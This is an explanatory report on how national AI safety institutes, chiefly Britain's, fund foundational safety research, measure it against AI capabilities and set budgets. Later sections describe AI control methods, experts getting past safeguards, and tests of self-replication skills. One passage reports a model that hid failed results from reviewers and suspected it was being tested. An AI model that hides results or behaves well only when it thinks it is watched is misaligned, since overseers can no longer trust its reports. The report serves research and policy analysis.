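# How national institutes set and fund research agendas for AI safety

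## What foundational AI safety research is and why governments fund it

Foundational AI safety research is research into methods and theory that could make future AI systems safe, as distinct from testing existing ones. Much of it concerns alignment, which means getting an AI system to do what its developers and users intend, even when nobody can check its work. The companies that build AI do a lot of this research, and universities do some. Since 2023, governments have also funded it, mostly through national institutes, which are government bodies that study the safety or security of advanced AI.

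Britain has published more about its national institute than any other country has. The UK AI Security Institute (the UK institute) is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and employs more than 100 technical staff. It tests models, does its own research and gives grants to outside researchers. Other countries' institutes do less, and some seem to do no foundational research.

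### Research, testing, standards and regulation

One of these jobs is testing. In 2026 the AI Security Institute compared open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with closed frontier models on hacking tasks. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models of their time, and closed ones stay on their developers' computers. Two open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, did about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. A minister can act on a finding like that, but it describes particular models and will become outdated as they do.

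Standards let different organisations be assessed against the same criteria. *AI Safety Institute Landscape*, an online tracker, describes Singapore's AI Verify as a framework of 11 principles for testing how well an organisation governs its AI. Regulation makes compliance compulsory. The tracker lists the EU AI Office as the only body of this kind with binding legal powers, and gives August 2026 as the start of enforcement under the EU's AI Act.

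The UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) work on "debate" is a fair example of foundational research. Debate is a proposed training method in which two AI systems argue and a person judges who won. Its proponents hope that honesty is the winning strategy, so that a system trained to win also learns to be honest. Debate is one kind of scalable oversight, which lets people supervise AI systems on tasks too hard for people to judge unaided. However, a dishonest debater can quickly build a tangled argument that an honest one would need exponentially longer to refute. The institute's *UK AISI's Alignment Team* describes a plan to fix this with new debate rules, and then to look for an "asymptotic guarantee", a proof that a training process with enough resources (good human data, training time, network capacity) will produce a system that meets a stated specification.

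Even a successful proof would not show that every answer is correct, because learning theory usually guarantees only a success rate of 1 − ε, where ε is a small error rate. If ε is one in a thousand, a system that gives a million answers will get about a thousand of them wrong. Those errors may be tolerable if they fall at random, but they are much worse if a capable model can choose where to make them. The institute's draft argument that debate is safe therefore has four parts: that training taught the systems to play the game well, that the game rewards correct answers, that behaviour stays similar after release, and that being right most of the time is safe enough. Each part breaks down into problems that a complexity theorist or a cognitive scientist could work on without having studied AI safety.

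Foundational research overlaps with testing. Researchers have to try debate on real models, and the institute plans to do so, but the purpose of these experiments is to learn what might work on future models.

### The economic argument for public money

The usual case for public funding starts from the idea of a public good. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel et al., 2025) defines this as something that one person can use without leaving less for others, and that nobody can stop others from using. A stable climate is a public good. A satellite network is not, because its owner can cut off people who refuse to pay, and neither are ocean fish, because each catch leaves fewer fish.

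Published safety knowledge fits the definition of a public good well. If a mathematician publishes a proof that some training method makes models honest, every AI company can use the result for free. Each company then has a reason to wait for someone else to pay for the research. *Friendly AI as a global public good* (Grace, 2016) made a version of this argument.

Suppose a piece of research costs C and is worth V to society, but the company that pays for it can capture only a fraction α of that value. Society gains if V is greater than C, while the company has a commercial reason to fund the research if αV is greater than C. Projects that meet the first condition but not the second are worth doing, yet they do not happen. If α is one tenth, a £1 million project must be worth more than £10 million before a company would fund it for profit. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) uses an α below 1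 to explain why companies build too few good tests of frontier AI, and the same reasoning applies to safety research.

How small α is remains a matter of judgement. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that "we should strongly suspect" an undersupply of exploratory safety research, because ideas and algorithms spill over to competitors more readily than machinery does and the researcher has to pay the whole cost up front. That wording seems about right, since the paper bases its inference on general features of research, not on measurements of safety research. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that much of the harm from AI falls on third parties, and that companies have less incentive to prevent harm when it is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace.

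Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, works through the incentives in a formal model. One company provides a language model, and several competing firms build services on it. They might be travel agencies whose chatbot gives customers bad legal advice about cancelled bookings. Each firm's cost per unit of output is

cost = a + b / (k + (n + 1)^ρ)^β

Here k is the amount of safety training data the firm pays for itself, and n is the amount the provider pays for. The constant a is the cost that would remain with perfect training, b sets the size of the penalty for unsafe behaviour, β sets how fast more data shrinks that penalty, and ρ discounts the provider's general data relative to the firm's own. A firm's k helps only that firm, while the provider's n helps all of them. But the provider has to bargain for its fees and recovers only part of the benefit, so it may invest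 too little. The competing firms generally invest more than would maximise the industry's profit, so in this model markets do not always neglect safety. However, foundational research looks much more like n than k, and Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risks.

Incentives also affect which safety research companies choose to do. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Thirty-one were about better use of human feedback in training. The main technique in this area, reinforcement learning from human feedback, adjusts a model towards answers that people rate highly. Researchers developed it for safety, but it also made chatbots more helpful and therefore easier to sell. Only two papers dealt with "safety by design", the attempt to build systems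 whose design guarantees their safety, for instance through formal proofs. Delaney and colleagues suggest that such long-term work "may be at odds with shorter term priorities". Only one of the 80 papers studied deliberately misaligned models, a topic that could invite regulation or legal liability.

This evidence is only suggestive. The count is over two years old and leaves out any work the companies didn't publish. It also includes 19 papers on mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to read a model's reasoning from its internal workings, and those papers are hard to see as product development.

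*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined a larger sample of 383 company papers and 795 university papers on safety and reliability. It also found that commercial incentives influenced research, but the neglected area this time was high-stakes problems of AI in use, such as persuasion or medical errors, which only 4 percent of the company papers dealt with. Companies concentrated on alignment and pre-release testing, which somewhat weakens the case for governments to fund alignment research in particular.

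Universities would be the natural place for work that companies skip, but they are short of computing power. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) reports that industry produced nearly 90 percent of notable AI models in 2024, while the research group Epoch AI identified none from academia. In a survey that year, a typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs (the processors that run AI) at a time, and 85 percent had no budget for cloud computing. *Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024) notes that academics who want to work at scale mostly have to team up with companies, on problems the companies care about. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) warns that outsiders without industrial computing power may be unable to check companies' claims about their own systems.

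Still, the evidence that a lack of computing power holds back academic researchers is mixed. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) cites a survey in which most academic researchers did not feel that computing power was their main constraint, but it also cites studies that found a lack of it kept them out of frontier research. These findings can both be true, because a proof about AI debate needs little computing power, while an experiment on a frontier model needs access to the model.

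### Would companies do the work anyway?

The main objection to government funding is that companies already have strong reasons to do safety research, and better means than any government. According to Delaney and colleagues, a good safety record attracts staff and customers, regulators may demand evidence of safety, and safer models are often more useful. Companies also have the models and the computing power, and their research is influential. Strauss and colleagues found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each drew far more citations for safety research than any of the six American universities in the sample.

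In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, the Bloomberg columnist Olson (2026) roughly estimated how many people at the leading AI companies work on safety. Mentat, a site that summarises AI news, reports the estimate as about 373 people at four companies. That is more than three times the technical staff of the UK institute, many of whom spend their time on testing. But it is only 3.4 percent of the companies' combined workforce, and the number varies widely between companies, from two or three people at xAI to some 200 at OpenAI.

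AI companies' promises have not been a reliable guide to their work on safety. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) recounts that in 2023 OpenAI pledged 20 percent of the computing power it had then secured, over four years, to the alignment of superintelligent AI. By September 2024 it had disbanded the team responsible. (Gan's own model gives safety research 5 percent of a company's computing power, but that is a scenario assumption, not evidence of what companies actually allocate.) In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades companies on safety, failed xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that the best overall grade was Anthropic's C+ and that the largest companies had weakened key commitments.

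*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026), a blogger's count of publications, comes closer to measuring research than grades for corporate conduct do. It found the safety share rising at OpenAI and falling at Anthropic. The count gives every blog post equal weight and relies on an AI model to classify titles, so the trend may reflect what companies chose to publicise.

The most useful testimony comes from OpenAI, which argues in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* (February 2026) that it is well placed to do research that depends on frontier models and heavy computing. It concedes that "labs do not retain a comparative advantage" in many other kinds of useful inquiry, and singles out conceptual and theoretical work that would matter if today's dominant methods stopped working. OpenAI backed this with $7.5 million for The Alignment Project, a fund for outside researchers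 that the UK institute created. The gift was good publicity and a small sum for OpenAI, but the company would have had little reason to make this concession if it could do all the research better itself.

The objection that companies would fund this research anyway is about half right. If a government pays for better training from human feedback, it will mostly buy what companies would have bought. Its funding adds more when it pays for theory that fits no company's plans, or for research whose results a company might prefer to keep quiet. Secrecy weakens the objection even where companies do the work, because a company can protect its return on a safety technique by not publishing it, which leaves its competitors' models no safer.

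Governments have a second reason to steer public money away from product-like work. Geoffrey Irving, who led teams at OpenAI and DeepMind before becoming the UK institute's chief scientist, writes in *Why I joined AISI* that safety work inside companies also speeds up AI progress in general. He thought the tradeoff was often worthwhile but was uneasy about it. Blomquist and colleagues point out that government research can have the same side effect, because some safety measures also advance capabilities.

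These reasons don't fully explain why a single country should pay, when its taxpayers will receive only a fraction of the worldwide benefit and governments can free-ride just as companies can. Blomquist and colleagues partly answer this by arguing that a state with enough resources and enough at stake may gain from providing a public good even if nobody else contributes.

### How the institutes arose

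Britain acted first. According to the Centre for Future Generations' *The AI Safety Institute Network*, the government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce on 24 April 2023 and appointed the technology investor Ian Hogarth to lead it on 18 June. That year, company leaders including Anthropic's Dario Amodei agreed to let the British government examine new models before release. In November, around the time of the international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute. It was renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025.

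The United States announced an institute in the same month, inside its standards agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and Japan followed in early 2024, as All Tech Is Human's *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes* relates. IAPS's *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* groups these three together as technical government bodies. By November 2024, when an international network of institutes first met, it had ten members, according to Digital Watch's *Are AI safety institutes shaping the future of trustworthy AI?*

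Foundational research came later than testing. When Irving joined the UK institute in April 2024, most of its technical work consisted of tests for dangerous capabilities and weak safeguards. The institute later announced, in *How we're addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations*, that it would do and fund more research on solutions, because AI capabilities were advancing faster than the means to control them. The Alignment Project followed in 2025, with the Canadian and Australian institutes among its backers.

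The record is patchier in other countries. In August 2026, the blog veda.ng reported that India's institute was still not a staffed directorate with published tests. Another blog, hey.paris, complained the same month that the US centre now put getting AI to market ahead of addressing catastrophic risk. China has no single government institute. Its closest equivalent is an association of existing institutions, whose role is the least certain entry in the table.

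| Institute | Founded | Host body | Role | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | November 2023 | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | Does research, funds it and tests | AI Security Institute |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | November 2023 | NIST | Mainly tests and coordinates | All Tech Is Human; hey.paris |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | November 2024 | Federal government, with the research organisation CIFAR | Funds research | *AI Safety Institute Landscape*; The Alignment Project |
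| Japan AI Safety Institute | Early 2024 | Information-technology Promotion Agency | Tests and coordinates | All Tech Is Human; *AI Safety Institute Landscape* |
| South Korea AI Safety Institute | November 2024 | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute | Tests and does some research | *AI Safety Institute Landscape* |
| Singapore AI Safety Institute | June 2022, as the Digital Trust Centre; renamed May 2024 | Nanyang Technological University and the state media and technology agency | Does research and coordinates | *AI Safety Institute Landscape*; veda.ng |
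| EU AI Office | May 2024 | European Commission | Regulates, tests and coordinates | *AI Safety Institute Landscape* |
| France's INESIA | January 2025 | Partnership of existing public bodies | Mainly tests and coordinates | *AI Safety Institute Landscape*; veda.ng |
| IndiaAI Safety Institute | Announced January 2025 | IndiaAI Mission | Coordinates | veda.ng |
| Australian AI Safety Institute | November 2025 | Department of Industry, Science and Resources | Tests and helps fund research | *AI Safety Institute Landscape*; The Alignment Project |
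| China AI Safety and Development Association | February 2025 | Network of existing institutions | Coordinates | No 2026 source |

Most of the entries here for institutes outside Britain come from secondary trackers, and the roles listed are especially approximate. An institute described as doing research may have only a few people improving its own tests.

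## Measuring whether safety research is keeping up with AI capabilities

Safety research is keeping up with AI capabilities if the methods for making a model safe are ready by the time companies build that model. A government that pays for the research needs some idea of whether this is happening, because that affects how much it should spend and how urgently. When the AI Security Institute announced its move into research on solutions, it wrote that the gap between capabilities and mitigations "is growing fast", but it gave no figure for the gap.

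The gap between safety research and AI capabilities is hard to measure because the two have no common unit. Researchers can get a rough measure of capability by setting tasks and counting how many a model completes. Safety is largely about what a model won't do, including in situations nobody has tried, so a year without accidents could mean that the model is safe or that it hasn't yet met a situation where it would fail. A safety method's value also depends on the model it is used on. For example, human checks on a model's work become less effective as the work gets harder, even if the checkers are just as skilled.

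### Time horizons

The best-known scale of capability comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, that it completes half the time. METR asks skilled people to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then gives the tasks to a model and fits a curve that relates success to length:

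P = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here P is the model's chance of success, t is the time a skilled person needs for the task, b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon. When t equals h, P is one half for any value of b.

If h is 27 hours and b is 1, the model would complete a three-hour task nine times in ten, but it would succeed 99 times in 100 only on tasks of about 16 minutes. The 99 percent horizon is probably the more interesting of the two for safety. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the organisation doesn't publish it because measuring it would take many more tasks, including very short ones, which are hard to design and to time people on.

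*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) reported that AI models' time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. The longest time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on METR's newer, harder tasks with checkable answers.

The doubling time is sensitive to the choice of tasks. When METR (2026) revised its task set in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, which raises the implied growth over a year from tenfold to seventeenfold. METR attributed the change to new tasks with a slightly different spread of difficulty. November's estimate of 3.6 months is about 110 days, but it uses yet another set of tasks, so it doesn't show that progress slowed during the year. METR has to keep changing the tasks because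 models keep finishing them. By the time of METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), the set it had just expanded was already "nearly saturated".

METR also describes the tasks as "cleaner" than most paid work, which involves other people and results that no program can score. It found that AI agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when their work was judged as a whole instead of scored by an algorithm.

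The November update included some tasks that call for judgement. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review article, reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff found none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Two tasks are thin evidence, but a lot of foundational safety research consists of deciding what to test and whether an argument is sound, while much capability research consists of making code run faster, which a computer can check. If AI first speeds up the work that a computer can check, it will help capability research more than safety research.

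### The UK institute's trends

The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on tests of more than 30 systems and covers models released up to October 2025. It applies METR's method to hacking. The length of hacking tasks that models could complete half the time rose from less than ten minutes in early 2023 to more than an hour in mid-2025. The institute estimates a doubling time of roughly eight months and calls this an upper bound, so growth may have been faster. This estimate is not directly comparable with the figure of 3.6 months, because the tasks and periods differ and the institute relied on experts' estimates of how long its tasks would take people.

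The institute's other measures rose too. In late 2023, the best models completed under 5 percent of software tasks that would take an expert at least an hour, and by mid-2025 they completed over 40 percent. In 2024, models overtook biologists with PhDs on its open-ended biology questions. The institute also tests some of the skills a model would need to copy itself across the internet, such as buying computing power and passing a bank's identity checks. On 11 of these tests, the best success rate rose from under 5 percent in early 2023 to over 60 percent in summer 2025. But the tests are simplified, models did badly at the later stages of the process, and the institute had no evidence of a model trying to copy itself unprompted.

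If anything, numbers like these are too low, because a model's score depends partly on how well the testers equip it. The institute spent two weeks improving the tools and instructions it gave to one leading model, and the model's score on a set of hacking tasks rose by nearly ten percentage points.

### How fast is AI speeding up AI research?

A government would also like to know whether AI progress is speeding up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most direct attempt to measure this, since Anthropic gave METR access to internal data. *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026), a letter from the company's head of UK and Ireland, restates the main finding that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at "around twice the rate" of March 2024 to October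 2025. METR attributes most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, with substantial uncertainty. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the range around that estimate as about 1.3 to 3 times. The low end would be a modest speed-up, but at the high end safety researchers would have a third of the time they had expected.

Outsiders cannot check the result because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Liam Byrne, the MP who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic about the redactions and raised them with the Prime Minister in an exchange published in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). White declined to give the committee the missing material and accepted that this makes METR's work hard to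 verify. Some of the best evidence on capabilities is therefore secret, even though capabilities are supposed to be easier to measure than progress in safety research.

### Counting papers and researchers

The simplest way to measure safety research is by how much of it is being done. The Emerging Technology Observatory, a data project at Georgetown University, estimated in 2024 that about 2 percent of AI research articles were about safety, although the number of safety articles had grown by 315 percent between 2017 and 2022.

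The 2 percent figure is hard to interpret. It depends heavily on what counts as safety, and it can fall while safety research is going well because people are publishing more papers about everything else. A proof that settles a major problem counts the same as a minor variation on an old experiment. The figure also excludes companies' unpublished work. AI tools are making papers easier to write, so growth in the number of papers will be weaker evidence of progress each year.

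Headcounts have a similar problem. Stephen McAleese, a writer on AI safety, estimated that about 300 people worked full-time on technical AI safety in 2022 and about 600 in 2025. That number doubled in three years, while METR's time horizon doubles in 3.6 months. This tenfold difference doesn't show whether safety research is keeping up, because there is no reason to think that a model with twice the time horizon takes twice as many people to make safe. It might take the same number of people, one good idea, or something that no number of people could supply in time. Olson's estimate of 373 safety staff at four companies has the same limitation, and any headcount will become a poorer guide as AI systems do more of the research.

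### Do safety benchmarks measure safety?

Benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, at least measure results. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren and colleagues tested whether safety benchmarks measure anything that capability benchmarks don't. They collected dozens of language models' scores on common tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding, and combined them into one capability score per model using principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of scores varies most. This score accounted for about three quarters of the variation between models. They then ranked the models by capability and by their results on each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely the rankings agreed.

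Scores on several well-known safety benchmarks correlated closely with general capability. The correlation was about 80 percent for TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat popular falsehoods, and for ETHICS, a test of moral judgement. A company could raise its scores on these benchmarks by building a bigger model, without doing any safety research, and then advertise the improvement as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing.

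On WMDP, by contrast, more capable models looked less safe, because they scored higher on its test of knowledge useful in making weapons. The results could also depend on the choice of statistic. One common measure of calibration, the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right, tracked capability very closely, while another barely did.

A benchmark can still be useful when its scores correlate highly with capability. If more capable models repeat fewer falsehoods, their users are better off. But the score can't show whether safety research is keeping up, since it would have risen with capability anyway. A better test is to compare models of equal capability and see what the safety work added.

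*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren and others, 2025) aims to measure honesty separately from accuracy. It first establishes what a model believes, then puts the model under pressure to say something else. Larger models held more accurate beliefs but were not more honest about them. A test like TruthfulQA mixes the two properties, though only accuracy seems to improve as models grow.

### How long safeguards hold up

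Resistance to misuse also doesn't seem to improve automatically with capability. The AI Security Institute compared models' scores on a standard science test with how well they withstood attacks in a public competition. The R² was 0.097, so differences in test scores accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in robustness. By Ren and colleagues' standard, this makes robustness a promising measure of safety work.

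The institute's headline figure is the time its experts need to get around a model's safeguards. For two leading systems released six months apart, the time needed to get around safeguards against biological misuse rose from 10 minutes to more than 7 hours, about a fortyfold increase. If this were treated as a trend, as METR treats time horizons, it would mean that safeguards double in strength every five weeks and are improving much faster than capabilities.

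The calculation is unreliable because it uses only two systems, in one of the most heavily defended areas of misuse. Basic attacks worked on other recent models, progress was slower outside biology, and safeguards on models that anyone can download were much weaker. The institute found a way past the safeguards of every system it tested, and concluded that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much effort a company puts into them. So the 7 hours may show what a company can achieve when it tries hard, using methods that researchers already had. That is encouraging, but a funder can learn little from it about the state of the research.

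Safeguards against misuse also cover only part of the problem. They are meant to stop people from getting harmful help from a model, and the AI Security Institute notes that they are not designed to resist a misaligned model trying to subvert them. A model that refuses every request from a would-be terrorist could still deceive its developers.

### How complete the arguments are

For alignment, the closest thing to a measure of progress may be a safety case sketch, which is a draft of a structured argument that a system is safe, with the unproved steps marked as research problems. The UK institute's sketch for debate, described in the previous section, has four parts, and one could track how many of them researchers have established.

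But the conclusion holds only if all four parts of the argument do. If researchers are 95 percent confident in each of three parts and 10 percent confident in the fourth, and the parts are independent, the argument looks three quarters finished, yet the chance that all of it holds is only about 9 percent. The share of finished parts can also fall when research makes progress. Someone who discovers a hidden assumption has done valuable work, but has also added an unsolved problem to the list, which makes the argument look less complete.

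A better measure might be the most capable model for which a given safety argument holds. AI control, for example, is a set of precautions designed to work even if a model tries to subvert them, such as having a second model flag suspicious actions for people to review. The AI Security Institute doesn't expect current control methods to work reliably beyond a certain level of capability, because reviewing the actions becomes too hard for people. If researchers could place that level on a scale such as the time horizon, a government could compare it directly with the models that companies are releasing. However, researchers mostly find out where a method fails by trying it on existing models, and the models of most interest don't exist yet.

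### The AI-45° Law

In July 2024, Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, a Chinese research institute, presented the "AI-45° Law", which describes how safety should keep up with capability. He and his colleagues developed it that December in *Towards AI-45° Law*. On a graph with capability on one axis and safety on the other, balanced development follows a 45-degree line, so that safety rises in step with capability. Under the law, short-term departures from the line are acceptable, but AI should not spend long below it, where safety lags, or long above it, where caution holds back useful technology. Zhou thought AI was below the line at the time.

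Despite its name, this is a reasonable recommendation, not an empirical law. It can't settle whether safety is keeping up, because the angle of a line on a graph depends on the units. A rise in the time horizon from one hour to 27 hours is a 27-fold increase, or fewer than five doublings. Recent progress curves steeply upwards when plotted in hours, but is close to a straight line when plotted in doublings. The safety axis has no agreed unit, so anyone can put today's models on either side of the line by choosing the scales.

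It is also unclear why 45 degrees would be the right angle. Each step in capability might require more safety work than the one before, for instance once models can hide what they are doing. If safety starts behind and rises at the same rate as capability, it will stay behind.

The laboratory has since tried to put the idea into practice. In 2025 it reported that SafeWork-R1, a model it had trained to improve in safety and capability together, scored 46.5 percent better on average on safety benchmarks than the model it started from. That average depends on which benchmarks are included, which is the problem Ren and colleagues identified. In risk assessments from the same year, the laboratory instead used thresholds, with "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" that no model should cross. It found that recent models had crossed some yellow lines but no red ones. Governments can use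 such thresholds to recognize a dangerous model without needing a unit of safety, but not to judge whether the research that would make it safe is any closer.

### The letter of 29 November 2026

The UK institute has had to rely on judgement because it has no good measure of safety. Its directors set out that judgement in a letter to the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, on 29 November 2026 (de Zoete and Burnikell, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026). The next day Burnham read two passages from the letter aloud to a committee of MPs (Liaison Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2026). According to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), he also asked the institute to publish the letter and used the occasion to call for an international agreement on AI safety.

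The directors "believe, though remain highly uncertain" that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them" if development stays on its current course. They are just as uncertain about how far the automation of AI research will go, and whether AI could eventually build more capable AI with no human involvement (recursive self-improvement).

The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), a Reuters story, mistakenly credited the letter with the claim that recursive self-improvement "has come a lot closer in recent months". In the Liaison Committee transcript, that is Burnham's own comment between the two passages he read out.

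*UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) gives the fullest press account of the letter's reasoning. Companies already use AI to develop new models. As they hand over more of the work, development could speed up while people become less able to monitor the AI systems doing it. There are "no known methods" for making a model consistently do what its developers intend, and no reliable evidence that current techniques would keep more capable systems safe.

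For the first step, the institute cites figures from the companies. OpenAI valued its research agents' usage in September at roughly twice what it paid its researchers, excluding shares. Anthropic reported that AI led less than 1 percent of its research and development in February and 26 percent in August. Faisal notes that no outsider has audited either number. The OpenAI figure depends on how the company prices its agents' work, and the Anthropic figure depends on what it means for AI to "lead" research. The figures are good evidence that companies are handing a lot of research to AI, but weaker evidence about how much faster the research is going.

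The claim about safety, by contrast, is that evidence is missing, not that progress is slow. That seems a good reason for caution, since whoever says a powerful system is safe should bear the burden of proof. But it doesn't show how quickly safety methods are improving, or whether they are falling further behind or catching up from a long way back. The evidence hardly supports a stronger word than the directors' "could".

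Faisal also describes the institute's tests of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which suggest that measurement is getting harder. The model hid failed results from reviewers. When it reviewed transcripts for known safety violations, it missed them in 19 percent of cases, and in 51 percent when it could also see the written reasoning behind the behaviour, so it is not yet a reliable substitute for human reviewers. In 85 percent of runs it suspected that it was being tested, and good behaviour under that suspicion is poor evidence of how a model will behave at other times.

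## Deciding how much public money to spend

A government has to set a budget for safety research even though it can't measure how well the research is keeping up with AI. It could estimate the size of the risk and work out what reducing it is worth, as some economists have tried to do. Or it could reserve a fixed share of its AI research money for safety. A group of prominent researchers has proposed one third. Britain's published plan for its institute uses neither method and mostly bases its budget on what the institute already costs.

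### Jones's cost-benefit model

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) tries to calculate how much to spend on reducing existential risk, by which he means the risk that AI kills everyone. He starts from Covid-19, which carried a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 percent. Americans responded by cutting back economic activity, which cost about 4 percent of GDP. Many experts think AI is at least as dangerous, so similar spending might be worthwhile. Jones admits there is little sense that 4 percent was the right response to the pandemic, and uses it only as a benchmark.

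In his model, people divide their income between consumption and reducing a one-off risk from AI. They do best when the last dollar they spend on safety is worth as much to them as the last dollar they consume, which gives

s / (1 − s) = η × δ × v

Here s is the share of income spent on safety, δ is the risk, v is the value of a person's remaining life in years of consumption, and η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. American agencies value a life at about $10 million when setting safety rules, which is about 180 times what an average American consumes in a year. With a 1 percent risk and an η of 0.01, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 0.018, so people should spend about 1.8 percent of a year's GDP. This calculation counts only people alive today.

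Jones then replaces η with more detailed assumptions. If nobody spends anything, the risk over the next ten years is 1 percent. Spending can remove at most half of this risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. On these figures, he calculates that the best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year. The answer falls to 8.3 percent if either the risk or the value of a life is half as large, and to 5.9 percent if spending can remove only a fifth of the risk. It rises to 29.5 percent if people also care about a future generation as large as the present one.

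All these inputs are uncertain, so Jones ran 10 million simulations with randomly chosen values. The average answer was 8.1 percent of GDP, but it was zero in a third of them. When Jones published the work as a book chapter, he kept the conclusion that spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year is justified in most scenarios.

However, the percentages in the March 2025 draft look too high given its assumptions. Under those assumptions, spending a year's GDP would cut a 1 percent risk by a quarter, or 0.25 percentage points. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth $25,000 per person, while a year's GDP is about $85,000 per person. Even the first dollars spent, which do the most good in the model, would each bring less than a dollar of benefit. The draft seems to count benefits in years of income but costs in ten-year periods, which would make safety spending look ten times as cost-effective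 as it is.

Heavy spending could still make sense if the risk is higher. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of existential risk was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. At 5 percent, spending the same year's GDP would bring a benefit worth $125,000 per person.

The assumption with the least evidence is how much safety the money buys. Agencies have long experience of valuing lives, and surveys give at least a range for the risk, but nobody knows how much spending a year's GDP on AI safety would reduce that risk. Growiec and Prettner avoid the problem in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) by comparing a risky future with one in which the spending is certain to work. They calculate that even at the lowest risk estimates among AI experts, a society should be willing to give up at least 10 percent of its consumption every year to avoid the danger,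 and they conclude that underinvestment in safety research is "colossal". But their figure is the most that certain success would be worth, and research may not succeed.

*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) questions δ instead. It objects that work like Jones's assumes a misaligned superintelligence would harm people and doesn't consider what incentives it would have to harm or help them.

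A national institute would find it more useful to start with its budget and calculate how much risk the spending must remove to be worthwhile. The UK institute's planned budget of £60 million a year comes to about £9 per resident over ten years. Suppose a life is worth $5 million, the lowest value in Jones's simulations, or about £3.7 million at the exchange rate of roughly $1.34 to the pound in Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The budget then pays for itself if it cuts each resident's risk of dying in an AI catastrophe by about one in 430,000. This is a good argument for having a budget, but it does little to determine the right size, because a budget ten times as large would still only have to cut the risk by one in 43,000. To choose between the two, a minister would need to know how much further the extra money would reduce the risk.

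### A third of AI research budgets

A government can set its safety budget as a fixed share of its spending on AI research. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and 23 colleagues, 2023; published in *Science* in May 2024) called on major technology companies and public funders to put at least a third of their AI research and development budgets into safety and ethical use. The paper describes this as comparable to what funders spend on capabilities. It doesn't derive that figure, but it argues that researchers have done little work on many of the problems, and that being unprepared would be far worse than preparing too early.

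A safety budget set as a share of AI spending also grows with the field. According to the article, investment in training the most advanced models was tripling every year. After three years at that rate, a flat safety budget would be 1/27 of its original size relative to that investment.

The size of a one-third share depends on which budget it is taken from. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reports that the government set aside £2 billion for its AI Opportunities Action Plan, including £240 million for the UK institute. The institute's share of that plan is 12 percent, and a third would be about £670 million. Its share of its parent department's £58.5 billion research budget over the same four years is only 0.4 percent.

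### What Britain spends

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT, 2025) planned to give the institute £66 million in 2025/26 and £60 million in each of the next four years, enough to "maintain current operations". Because prices rise, the £60 million will buy a little less each year.

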